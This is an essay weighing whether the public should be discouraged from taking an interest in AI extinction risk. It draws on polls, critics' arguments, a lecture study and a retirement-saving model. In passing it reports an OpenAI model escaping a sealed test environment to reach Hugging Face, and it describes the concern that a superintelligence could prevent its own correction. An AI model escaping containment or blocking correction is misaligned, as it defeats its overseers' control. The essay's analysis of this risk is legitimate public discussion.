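# Whether Public Interest in AI Existential Risk Should Be Discouraged

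## What curbing interest in AI risk would mean

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, including outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control over their own affairs. Warnings about this risk go back many years, and philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made the best-known early case in 2014. The debate stayed mostly among specialists until September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people learned that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or higher.

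Some people think the general public would be better off not knowing about existential risk from AI. In their view, talk of extinction frightens people who can do little about it and pushes them into worse decisions. If they are right, public discussion of the risk does a lot of harm, to those who hear it and to others. That would not settle whether to discourage it, because the discussion may also do some good.

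### Why researchers disagree about the risk

The worry starts with how companies build AI. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting a very large number of internal values until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the system can end up pursuing something they did not intend. While such systems are weaker than people, people can spot the fault and correct it. A superintelligence, a system better than humans at almost any intellectual task, might foresee the correction and prevent it.

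Alignment is the work of matching an AI system's goals to human intentions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan to solve it for superintelligence, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reproduces the post in full in his sceptical piece *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term.

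People can take the risk seriously while thinking it unlikely. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, holds that reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. It argues that urgent investigation and precautions are warranted if there is a 1% chance that, within a decade, humanity will develop technology it might not survive. It adds that humanity could lose its influence gradually, without any sudden jump in what AI can do.

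In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that human extinction would be extremely unlikely even if AI became superintelligent. One species wipes out another, they write, by competing for its resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and current AI does none of these. They also argue that because AI depends on people for power, chips and cables, it would have reason to keep them alive until machines ran the whole supply chain, from mines to data centres. Each step towards that point would give people a chance to intervene. The argument relies heavily on people noticing those chances and acting on them, which depends on politics as much as on the technology.

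Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, objected in a 2018 newspaper essay that the fear of AI confuses intelligence with the wish to dominate. He argued that evolution combined the two in humans, but engineers don't have to. Marcus expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but complains that he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how it would lead to the death of every human.

The two camps can draw opposite lessons from the same incident. An OpenAI model got out of a test environment that was meant to be sealed and reached the data platform Hugging Face. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might come about, Coxon pointed to this episode. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) relays the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's view that the usual safeguards were off, engineers had inadvertently left a route to the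 internet, and the company lacked proper security. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall reports a similar view among security experts, who think the incidents on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic.

### The argument and its premises

Nobody appears to have published the whole case for discouraging public interest in one place. Its parts turn up in essays, news reports and forum discussions. Put together, they make this argument:

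1. Most members of the public cannot change whether AI causes a catastrophe.
2. Learning about the risk frightens them.
3. Fear harms their wellbeing and their decisions.
4. Their attention brings little benefit, to themselves or to anyone else.
5. So they are better off not taking an interest.

The premises about powerlessness and fright also appear in news coverage of Coxon's warning. Forlini (2026), who covers AI for *Fortune*, wrote that such posts leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next", and that Coxon had failed to say what anyone was supposed to do. Forlini presents this as a reporter's impression.

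Pinker's essay comes closest to making the whole argument, though it is about doomsday talk in general and AI is one of many examples. Pinker argues that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. He says fear of a mythical "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons was used to justify the 2003 invasion. He adds that people can only worry about so much, so exotic scenarios make well-established ones seem less urgent. His greatest concern is fatalism, since people who believe humanity is finished have no reason to sacrifice anything to save it. He also cites the journalist Gregg Easterbrook's idea that "collapse anxiety" keeps Americans from becoming happier as they grow richer.

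The evidence for these last two points is thin. On fatalism, Pinker cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the grim outlook meant focusing on themselves and those they love. But people can agree with that statement without giving up on public problems, and gloomy people may hold both beliefs without either causing the other. Pinker offers no measurement to support Easterbrook's suggestion. A reply in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) argued the opposite about motivation, saying that people who do not recognise a danger will never find the means or the will to prevent it.

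### Which premises depend on the risk being real

A false belief can frighten people as much as a true one. So we can judge whether learning about the risk frightens people, and whether fear harms wellbeing, without knowing how likely extinction is.

Decisions are a harder case. Someone who stops saving for retirement because of AI will be poorer in old age if no catastrophe comes, but the savings would have been useless if one does. Whether the choice was reasonable at the time depends on how probable the catastrophe was and how much hardship the person risked if it didn't come.

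If there is no risk, there is nothing to change, so the premise that people are powerless to change it is trivially true. If there is a risk, almost no individual can change it, but the public as a whole may be able to, just as votes together decide an election even though a single vote rarely does.

The claim that public attention brings little benefit depends mainly on whether AI poses an extinction risk. If it doesn't, there is no such risk for attention to reduce. If it does, even a very small reduction is worth a lot because it applies to everyone alive. In a world of about eight billion people, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. Attention may not achieve any such reduction, and badly directed attention could raise the risk, but the claim of "little benefit" still needs more evidence than the observation that each person's influence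 is tiny. Attention might have some value even if the extinction scenario is wrong. Richards and colleagues allow that talk of rogue superintelligence draws policymakers and the public to AI safety, although they worry that using such an emotive issue this way could backfire.

Pinker writes that people's emotions are "irrelevant if the risks are real", which concedes more than he needs to. Frightened people suffer whether or not the danger exists, and their suffering counts as a social harm in both cases. If the danger is real, there may also be a large benefit to weigh against that harm. Other harms, such as money and effort wasted on precautions, arise only if the danger is imaginary.

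The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. "Better off" may refer to the person who hears the warning or to society. A person could be happier not knowing about the risk, while everyone else loses a voter who would have pressed for safer AI. Interest also differs from fear. Many people can follow a frightening subject out of curiosity, or agree in a poll that a risk exists, without losing sleep, and the argument gives them no reason to stop.

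### Four different proposals

Someone who accepts every premise still has to decide what to do. People discussing the subject tend to conflate four proposals that differ in who would act and in what would have to be proved to justify them.

| Proposal | Who acts | What they do | What the evidence would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | A person who is already suffering | Cuts back on the topic, or follows it differently | This person feels and functions better |
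| Avoidance advice | Members of the general public | Do not read, think or talk about AI existential risk | The gain to ordinary people exceeds what society loses when public attention falls |
| Communicator restraint | Those who know about the risk | Choose not to address the general public about it | Speakers can foresee how the public will react, and silence does less harm than speech |
| Suppression | Governments or online platforms | Remove or block discussion so that people cannot find it | Blocking works, and its benefits exceed the harm of giving someone the power to block |

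Good evidence for personal advice would not prove the other three proposals. Suppose a trial found that badly frightened people slept better after a month without AI news. A therapist would then have good reason to recommend such a month to a patient in the same state. But the trial would not be evidence about people who were never frightened, just as the advice to a hypochondriac to stop looking up symptoms is no reason for everyone else to ignore a lump. Public debate also loses almost nothing when one anxious reader withdraws, but it would end if everybody did, along with any pressure it put on companies and governments.

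For years, people who follow AI risk closely have advised one another on how to handle their own alarm about it. One emphatic version holds that if a person's heart is pounding over a danger that nothing done in the next few minutes could affect, the alarm does not fit the person's actual surroundings. The proposed remedy is to notice the thoughts as they come, turn attention back to breathing and physical sensation, and return to the problem, if at all, from a calmer state. Some people who give this advice say outright that the danger is real. Others in the same circles object that the advice treats all fear as a kind of illusion. They say that many people who expect a catastrophe feel no such turmoil, and that people have often done good work before getting their emotions in order.

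People can cope with AI risk while still paying attention to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent people to warn of extinction, considers it a cliché to go mad as the world ends, and declines to act it out. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), he doubts that his method will work for more than a few other people.

Some people have wanted communicators to hold back for reasons that have little to do with anyone's peace of mind. By 2022, some people in the effective altruism movement expected blunt public warnings to cause social havoc, including falling stock markets, movements to destroy machines, and people breaking laws because they felt nothing mattered any more. They did not support this forecast with evidence about how people had reacted to earlier warnings. Some who took it seriously did not consider it a decisive reason for restraint, since an upheaval might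 also bring regulation that slowed AI down.

A narrower position is that AI developers should be afraid, because fear makes them careful, but the public and regulators should not be. On this view, ignorant meddling would drive research underground, away from knowledgeable critics who might catch a mistake. This argument is about policy, so it could be correct even if fear did the public no harm. It fails if outside pressure makes companies more careful.

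*Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) suggests that trying to scare people about AI risk might be "both ineffective and unkind". Valentine wrote it for LessWrong, a forum where AI risk has long been a central subject, and had heard people there say that saving for retirement was pointless and ask whether it was ethical to have children. In Valentine's account, the community had spent about two decades trying to scare people into action. Valentine argues that this makes sense in a burning house, where everyone must move at once, but that in a house sinking into quicksand over decades, it leaves the occupants exhausted and in the same danger. Valentine also suspects that some of the dread comes from early emotional pain that people project onto the world, but admits that this idea may be wrong and would be hard to disprove.

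Valentine proposed only that the community reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025, and expressly declined to challenge the warnings under way at the time. Valentine addressed the proposal to the people giving the warnings and did not tell the public to avoid the subject. One commenter objected that most people they knew who expected powerful AI fairly soon had 2032 to 2037 in mind, so an uneventful 2028 would prove little.

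Neither Pinker nor Valentine proposes suppression. Suppression would need much more support than the premises about fear provide, because it would prevent people from looking the subject up, while people who are only advised against it can still do so.

### Critics who think the warnings are false

Several of the harshest critics of the September 2026 warnings object to the warnings' claims or effects, though they sound as if they want the public to stop thinking about extinction. Marcus argued at length that the scenario in which AI kills everyone by 2030 does not hold up, and told readers that they need not worry about it. Marcus also accuses the people who spread such warnings of having made the AI companies richer, a charge that would stand even if the warnings had distressed nobody.

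Philip Ball, a science writer, complained in September that Hubinger's figure seemed "plucked out of thin air" and that the media were ill-equipped to handle such claims. He wanted interviewers to press Coxon harder. In October he went further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, writing that the AI industry had imposed the extinction story on everyone else and that it was time to challenge it. Ball thinks the alarm may serve as a smokescreen for present harms such as fraud and deepfakes, but in both pieces he calls for more public scrutiny and better discussion of the subject.

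Friends, neighbours and relatives were coming to the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors for reassurance. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) gave anxious readers a reading list, beginning with their own book against AI hype, and told them to take as much of the list as they found helpful.

If these critics are right that AI will not cause human extinction, there is no extinction for public attention to prevent, and much of the fear is wasted. That is a reason to correct the belief, which requires discussing the subject. If the critics are wrong, their reassurance would leave people calm about a real danger. Neither case gives a reason to tell people who believe the risk is real, and who may be right, to take no interest in it.

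## Measuring how many people are afraid and how much they suffer

Discouraging public interest in AI risk can reduce suffering only if hearing about the risk makes people suffer. Polls regularly find that most Americans think AI poses some danger to humanity, but people can hold that opinion without suffering because of it.

For a warning about AI risk to harm someone, the person has to hear it, believe at least part of it, and feel afraid. The fear then has to grow into distress, meaning fear or low mood strong enough to impair sleep, work, relationships or enjoyment. The warning also has to cause the distress, since an anxious person who had never heard of AI risk might have lost sleep over something else. Polls measure belief fairly well and fear roughly. To estimate the harm, researchers would also need to know how many frightened people are in distress, how long the distress lasts, and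 how much of it the warnings caused.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X on September 8. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and said he was leaving the industry. He said their safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

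Evan Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct, and gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. He is a well-placed researcher, but he presented the number as what he "personally" thought, not as a company forecast.

The story then moved quickly into general news. On September 10, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described an "AI twilight zone" in which most people found AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer search engine, while many of the people building it feared it could destroy humanity. A week later, local television stations' websites were carrying Brown's (2026) Scripps News article, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Its summary said that, according to people in the industry, AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. People who read only the summary would not have learned how likely anyone thought this was.

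*Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), published by CNN on September 28, contains interviews with frightened parents. It begins with Molly Kinder, a 46-year-old mother of three in Washington, who was reading posts by AI insiders as she walked home from dropping her children at school. She stopped a block from where she had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye. Kinder runs an organisation that studies AI's effects on jobs and already knew a good deal about how the technology might disrupt society, but she told CNN that she "immediately reacted to it as a mother" and cleared her schedule.

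In the *Chicago Sun-Times* column *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, Steinberg mentions one neighbour who confided how worried she was and another who was storing freeze-dried food.

These accounts show that the warnings frightened some people, including at least one who was well informed about AI, but they don't show how many. A reporter looking for frightened parents will find some in any large country, and reporters rarely write about parents who read the same posts and weren't worried. Kinder's reaction that September morning was plainly strong, but it could have faded within days or lasted for months.

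### What the polls measured

Pollsters have asked very different questions about AI's dangers. Public First, a London firm polling for Politico, asked Americans how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity, which measures belief. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results. Two other pollsters asked how concerned people were, which comes closer to measuring feeling. Quinnipiac University Poll asked about human survival in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and YouGov (2023) asked about the possibility that AI would end the human race.

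The remaining two surveys cover AI more broadly. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* tracks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) covers the latest ranking from Chapman University's yearly survey of Americans' fears.

| Poll | Date | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
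|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, via The Express Tribune | September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 US adults, online | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30, 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| YouGov | April 3, 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Concern that AI will cause the end of the human race | 19% very concerned, 27% somewhat |
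| Pew Research Center | June 22–28, 2026 | US adults | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 37% equally, 9% more excited |
| Chapman University, via Marketplace | Spring 2026 | US adults | Fear of each item on a long list | AI harming politics ranked 3rd, AI hurting the economy 7th |

Only the first three concern the survival of humanity, and only the first two of those date from after the September warnings. Those two found similar majorities, 63% and 73%, but a respondent could easily be in one and not the other. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may still be "very concerned" about it because so much is at stake, while someone who rates the risk as moderate may give it no further thought.

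Survey answers are hard to interpret because people who say they are "concerned" could mean that the outcome would be bad, or that they are worried about it even after allowing for how unlikely it is. People can also say they are concerned without being very distressed. When YouGov asked about technology in general, 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, and 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation, but this doesn't show that 84% of Americans are suffering over misinformation.

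Stated beliefs about extinction are also hard to take at face value. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction. 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons, 62% for an act of God, and 25% for an alien invasion. One American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine. We would notice if a quarter of the country lived in dread of aliens, so many of these answers probably express a general sense that terrible things could happen, formed on the spot when people were asked.

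Yahoo/YouGov (2025) provides similar evidence from a poll of 1,770 US adults, conducted October 23 to 27, 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. An Android Central headline about the poll said that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. Yet 61% of respondents called it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. If more than half also said AI would destroy humanity, then more than one in ten must have given both answers. The answers aren't strictly contradictory, since AI could kill people without being smarter than them. But the usual argument for extinction starts from AI that is smarter than people, so some respondents evidently had a different scenario in mind, or no definite one.

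The Chapman ranking produced the most alarming headline. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting...* (Tangermann, 2026) pointed out that fears about AI ranked above the fear of someone close falling seriously ill or dying. But the ranking can't show which fear is more intense, because it orders fears by the percentage of people who say they are afraid or very afraid (Chapman University, *What are Americans really afraid of?*, 2025). A mild fear that many people share can therefore rank above an intense fear that fewer people have.

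The order of the 2025 results can look odd if we read it as a scale of suffering. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) found that 50.7% of Americans were afraid of companies tracking their personal data and 41.2% were afraid of becoming seriously ill, though few people would choose the illness over the tracking. Ashley Kranjac, a Chapman sociologist, cautioned that the 2026 top ten "doesn't tell the full story", because many other fears had fallen. The two AI fears in that top ten were about politics and the economy, so they don't measure how many people fear extinction.

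### What changed after the warnings

Much of the public's unease predates Coxon's resignation. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Chapman collected its 2026 responses in the spring, and the Yahoo/YouGov poll came almost a year before the warnings.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. The question was about daily life, so it could have missed a rise in fear of extinction. But if the warnings had made people feel much worse about AI in general, some of that change should have appeared in the answers.

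Concern about extinction has fallen as well as risen. YouGov (2023) found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned in April of that year, and 43% when it repeated the question in November. A late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults, summarised in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, put the figure at 36%. The ten-point fall is too large to be sampling error. It happened while AI was getting steadily more capable, probably because public attention had moved on.

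Attention can also push the figure up quickly. In Britain, YouGov had asked people since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and at first only 5% picked robots or AI. *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat* (YouGov, 2023) reported a sudden rise after six years of tracking. That year, ChatGPT became famous and leading scientists signed a public statement about extinction. News coverage is the obvious explanation, though people were also using the new systems themselves.

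National averages don't show the growing political divide in concern about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among American liberals, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Both groups could have read the same warnings, so exposure alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Political loyalty may affect which warnings people see and believe, or some people may be using the question to express their opinion of the AI industry and the government.

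Survey results conflict on whether people who are more familiar with AI fear it more. In YouGov's 2023 survey of extinction threats, 63% of people who used AI tools often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In Chapman's 2026 survey, heavy users worried less about AI. The surveys covered different fears, and their heavy users were different kinds of people. Those in 2023 were early enthusiasts who may have followed debates about AI's risks, while those in 2026 were a much more ordinary group. Knowing more about AI does not reliably make people more or less afraid of it.

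### Fear of extinction and fear for jobs

Someone who says AI keeps them up at night may be afraid of losing their job. Discouraging talk of extinction would not help that person, so a count of AI anxiety that includes job fears overstates how much anxiety the policy could relieve.

People have quickly become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Far fewer people have thought their own jobs were at risk. In the late-2024 survey that MarketingProfs summarised, 72% said they were not concerned about AI costing them their own job or hours, though that was before much of the recent progress in AI, and the share may have fallen since. In Chapman's 2025 list, 49.2% feared AI replacing people in the workforce, and 44.6% feared being unemployed themselves.

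People often judge a danger to be worse for the country than for any particular person. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and found that 48.6% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7% thought it that risky for the average American. This gap is a reason to doubt that high levels of concern mean high levels of distress. This reason may be weaker for extinction than for unemployment, because people can expect to keep their jobs while others lose theirs, but they can't expect to survive human extinction.

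In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. These results are compatible because Quinnipiac made people choose between the two fears, and many people have both. Gallup found Americans split over whether AI threatens to harm humans and society, but 59% expected it to reduce the need for people to do important or creative work. People can dislike and resent where AI is heading without thinking about extinction.

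Many people who tell pollsters they are concerned about AI hold fairly moderate views about what to do. Quinnipiac found 86% support for making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed them down. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was good enough and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue. People normally want safety standards for hazards they take seriously, from aircraft to medicines, and most of them are not distressed.

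### What one evening's lecture did to beliefs

Polls can't show whether hearing about the risk changes anyone's mind, because the people polled have heard different amounts for different reasons. A March 2026 study at Harvard University, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), got somewhat closer by surveying the same people before and after a book talk. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction. He spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

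Attendees answered anonymous surveys on their phones. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". They also rated their confidence in that answer and how strongly they agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

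About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the two surveys for 89 of them. The average estimate, taking the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Afterwards, 29 people gave a higher answer, six gave a lower one, and 54 gave the same one. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority was already at 93% and rose to 96%.

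People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of these 15 people, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. If the same pattern held elsewhere, each new warning would change fewer minds as more of the public became familiar with the argument.

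This audience was far from typical. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with a blunt title, and their median estimate was already about 50% before Soares spoke. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, although their version did not ask them to assume that companies went unimpeded.

There was also no control group, such as similar people who took the two surveys an hour apart with a lecture on another subject in between, so we don't know how much answers would have changed without this talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some attendees may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk upset or annoyed them, the matched group is missing the people whose reactions matter most here. The second survey came straight after the event, so nobody knows whether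 the new estimates lasted even a week.

The study is decent evidence that an hour of persuasion can raise the estimates of interested newcomers. It provides almost no evidence about suffering, because none of the questions covered mood, worry or sleep. The attendees also became more confident in their views. Some people may find a settled opinion easier to live with than a vague suspicion, but for others the greater certainty would be the worst part.

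### From belief to distress

The United States has roughly 270 million adults. If 17% of them consider it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, as the Politico poll found, that is about 46 million people. If one in a hundred of those people is distressed by it, that makes 460,000, which is a serious public health problem but a small part of the country's mental ill health. If one in four is, the number is over 11 million. The poll is equally consistent with both figures, so we cannot use it to determine whether the harm is modest or enormous.

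Asking people directly about worry helps a little. In April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults, using separate questions about worry over AI's negative effects and about the chance of extinction within 10 and 50 years, so that a belief about extinction isn't counted as worry. But even a direct question about worry comes after the interviewer has brought up AI, and a person who has just spent five minutes answering questions about human extinction is likely to report more worry than they felt before the survey.

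If people who follow AI existential risk closely turned out to be more anxious than people who don't, that would not show that the coverage made them anxious. Frightening articles might have done so, but anxious people also seek out frightening news, often to check whether the danger has passed, and they would probably have found another subject if AI had not been available. Losing a job or going through a divorce could also leave someone with more worry and more time to spend online. Less coverage would make people much calmer only if the articles were causing the anxiety.

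Self-selection also affects personal accounts. People who post about their AI dread, or agree to talk to a reporter about it, are more affected than people who don't. A study of AI risk forum members would have the same problem. Many members also work on the subject, have friends who do, and hear about it every day, so although their distress may be real, researchers could infer little from it about a shop assistant who saw one headline.

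These errors mostly exaggerate the harm, but others could hide it. Very distressed people may skip surveys, especially surveys about what frightens them. Parents may hide their fear in front of their children, and men may be less willing than women to admit it. An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. If 99 out of 100 people are unaffected by a warning and one stops sleeping, the average change in wellbeing will be close to zero, even though that person needs help.

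Measuring how much people suffer requires knowing how long their distress lasts, as well as how many people feel it. The YouGov figures show that concern can subside within a year or two without anybody solving the problem. Distress may fade faster than concern because people get used to a threat that does not arrive, or more slowly if each new incident revives it. A poll taken the week after a resignation captures the reaction near its height, so multiplying that reaction by 12 would not give a reliable estimate of distress over a year.

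### How researchers could measure the harm

The most useful study would be an experiment with ordinary adults who have not volunteered for anything about AI. Researchers would first measure each person's anxiety, sleep and ability to work, without mentioning AI. For anxiety, they could use a standard questionnaire such as the GAD-7, which covers how often in the past two weeks someone has felt nervous or been unable to stop worrying. They would then randomly assign people to three groups. One would read a real warning about extinction from AI, another an equally grim story about a different danger, and the third something neutral. The researchers would repeat the measurements after a day, a week and three months.

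A study should compare stories about AI risk with a grim story about something else, to reflect what people would have read instead. If a report about war upsets readers just as much, removing AI from the news would leave them about as unhappy as before. Asking people what has been keeping them awake, before mentioning AI, would show how many name it.

Such an experiment would have to be very large. Suppose 10% of U.S. adults are in distress in a typical week, and hearing about AI risk raises this to 11%, or 2.7 million more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 15,000 people in each group. A normal opinion poll of 2,000 would almost certainly miss it, so finding no effect in a small study would be weak evidence that there is none.

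It would also be limited because one article is much less exposure than weeks of headlines, and by late 2026 many participants would already have heard the warning. Deliberately frightening people is an ethical problem too, though researchers could reduce it by using stories that already circulate widely and excluding anyone in acute difficulty.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by studying September 2026. Large health surveys often interview people on different days over many months. If one was running at the time, researchers could compare the sleep and anxiety of people interviewed just before September 8 with those of people interviewed just after. Only a small circle of people knew that Coxon was about to resign, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. The comparison would also pick up the effects of any other bad news that month, so researchers would need to check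 whether the change was largest among people who had heard the most about AI and had been no more anxious than others beforehand.

Following the same people into 2027 would then show how long any increase lasted. Two bad weeks for a million people would be a real harm, but a small one compared with even a slight change in the chance of a catastrophe. There would be a much stronger reason to change how the public hears about the risk if those people were still sleeping badly a year later.

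## Checking whether fear has harmed long-term plans

Some of the harm from fear would not show up in measures of mood. Someone who stops paying into a pension because of AI could be poor at 70, even if they feel calm about the decision now. A person who leaves university or decides against having children for the same reason may regret it for decades. If public warnings push many people into choices like these, the harm could be far greater than a few nights of lost sleep.

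But changing a plan is a mistake only if the change is larger than the danger warrants. To judge that, we need a benchmark for how much a sensible person would change their plans in response to a given risk.

### How much a 10% risk should change saving

Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk over a decade is roughly 10%. The annual hazard, h, is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If h is the same every year, the chance of getting through ten years is (1 − h)^10. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives 1 − h ≈ 0.9895, so the annual hazard is about 1.05%. An American of about 60 has a similar risk of dying from ordinary causes in the next year, and most 60-year-olds still make plans.

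Small yearly risks add up over a working life. If the risk stayed at 1.05% a year, the chance of avoiding the catastrophe would be about 90% over 10 years and 72.9% over 30 years (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

To see what this means for saving, suppose a life has two equal periods, work and retirement. A person earns all their income in the first period, chooses a share s of it to save for the second, and survives to retirement with probability p. Suppose also that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, so doubling spending adds the same satisfaction at any starting level. Finally, suppose there is no discounting, so the person values satisfaction in retirement as much as satisfaction now, apart from the chance of dying before then.

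The person then chooses s to make this sum as large as possible:

ln(1 − s) + p × ln(s)

The first term is the satisfaction from spending now, and the second is the satisfaction from spending later, multiplied by the chance of being alive then. Saving slightly more reduces the first term at a rate of 1/(1 − s) and raises the second at a rate of p/s. The person should save more as long as the gain exceeds the loss, so the two rates are equal at the best value of s. Setting them equal and rearranging gives s = p/(1 + p).

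Under this formula, a person who faces no risk should save half their income. Few people save that much. Retirement is usually shorter than working life, and state pensions cover part of its cost. We can allow for this by lowering the weight on retirement until a person sure to survive would save 10% of their income.

| Chance of living to spend the savings | Share saved, two equal periods | Share saved by someone who would otherwise save 10% |
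|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 47.4% | 9.1% |
| 72.9% | 42.2% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

So a 10% risk justifies saving a little less, but not giving up saving. Even someone who puts their chance of survival at 50% should still save about half to two-thirds of what they otherwise would.

This result partly reflects the use of a logarithm, which makes having nothing to spend in retirement infinitely bad, so saving nothing is never the best choice unless death is certain. Real people may have a state pension, a house or earlier savings, and some of them could reasonably stop saving. In the version with two equal periods, a person who faces no risk should stop once these other resources are worth as much as their working income. With a 10% risk, they should stop at 90% of that income. The risk therefore changes the answer from "save something" to "save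 nothing" only for people whose other resources are already worth between 90% and 100% of their working income.

The timing of the danger also matters. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), a column published two weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, asked whether it was still worth investing in a pension. A 10% risk spread evenly over four years is about 2.6% a year. If that rate continues, the chance of reaching a retirement 30 years away is less than half. But if the danger comes from a single transition to superintelligence, those who survive it may face little further risk, and the chance of reaching retirement stays near 90%.

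The model also leaves out most of what AI might do to the economy. If AI makes everyone rich, today's savings will matter less, and if it makes money useless, they won't matter at all. If AI takes over most paid work without killing anyone, people who own assets could be much better off than people who have only their labour to sell, which is a reason to save more. Someone who fears losing a job in five years needs savings well before retirement. Since some of these possibilities favour saving less and others favour saving more, the figures in the table are a guide only to how much the risk of death should change saving, and are not general financial advice.

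### What people have done because of AI

The best-known story about pensions comes from *No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (Tobes, 2024). At a party in London in 2022, an AI alignment researcher told Tobes that no one at the researcher's workplace took more than the minimum possible pension, because they all doubted they would need it. The title overstates the story, since people who take the minimum still save. Under British rules, the minimum for most employees was then 8% of a band of their earnings, including the employer's share. The story is also second-hand, and Tobes says his memory is "so so". He says only that he wondered over the next few weeks whether to put less into his own pension.

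In June 2023, Tobes held an event in London on governing AI and asked the roughly 70 attendees to plot their views on a graph. The largest cluster was around a 25% chance of catastrophe, with powerful AI about 20 years away. The second largest was around a 75% chance of everyone being killed in about seven years. If the second group was right, they had good reason to cut their pension contributions heavily, but the first group had little reason to change theirs much. Both groups were worried about AI, so a worried person who saves less may or may not be overreacting.

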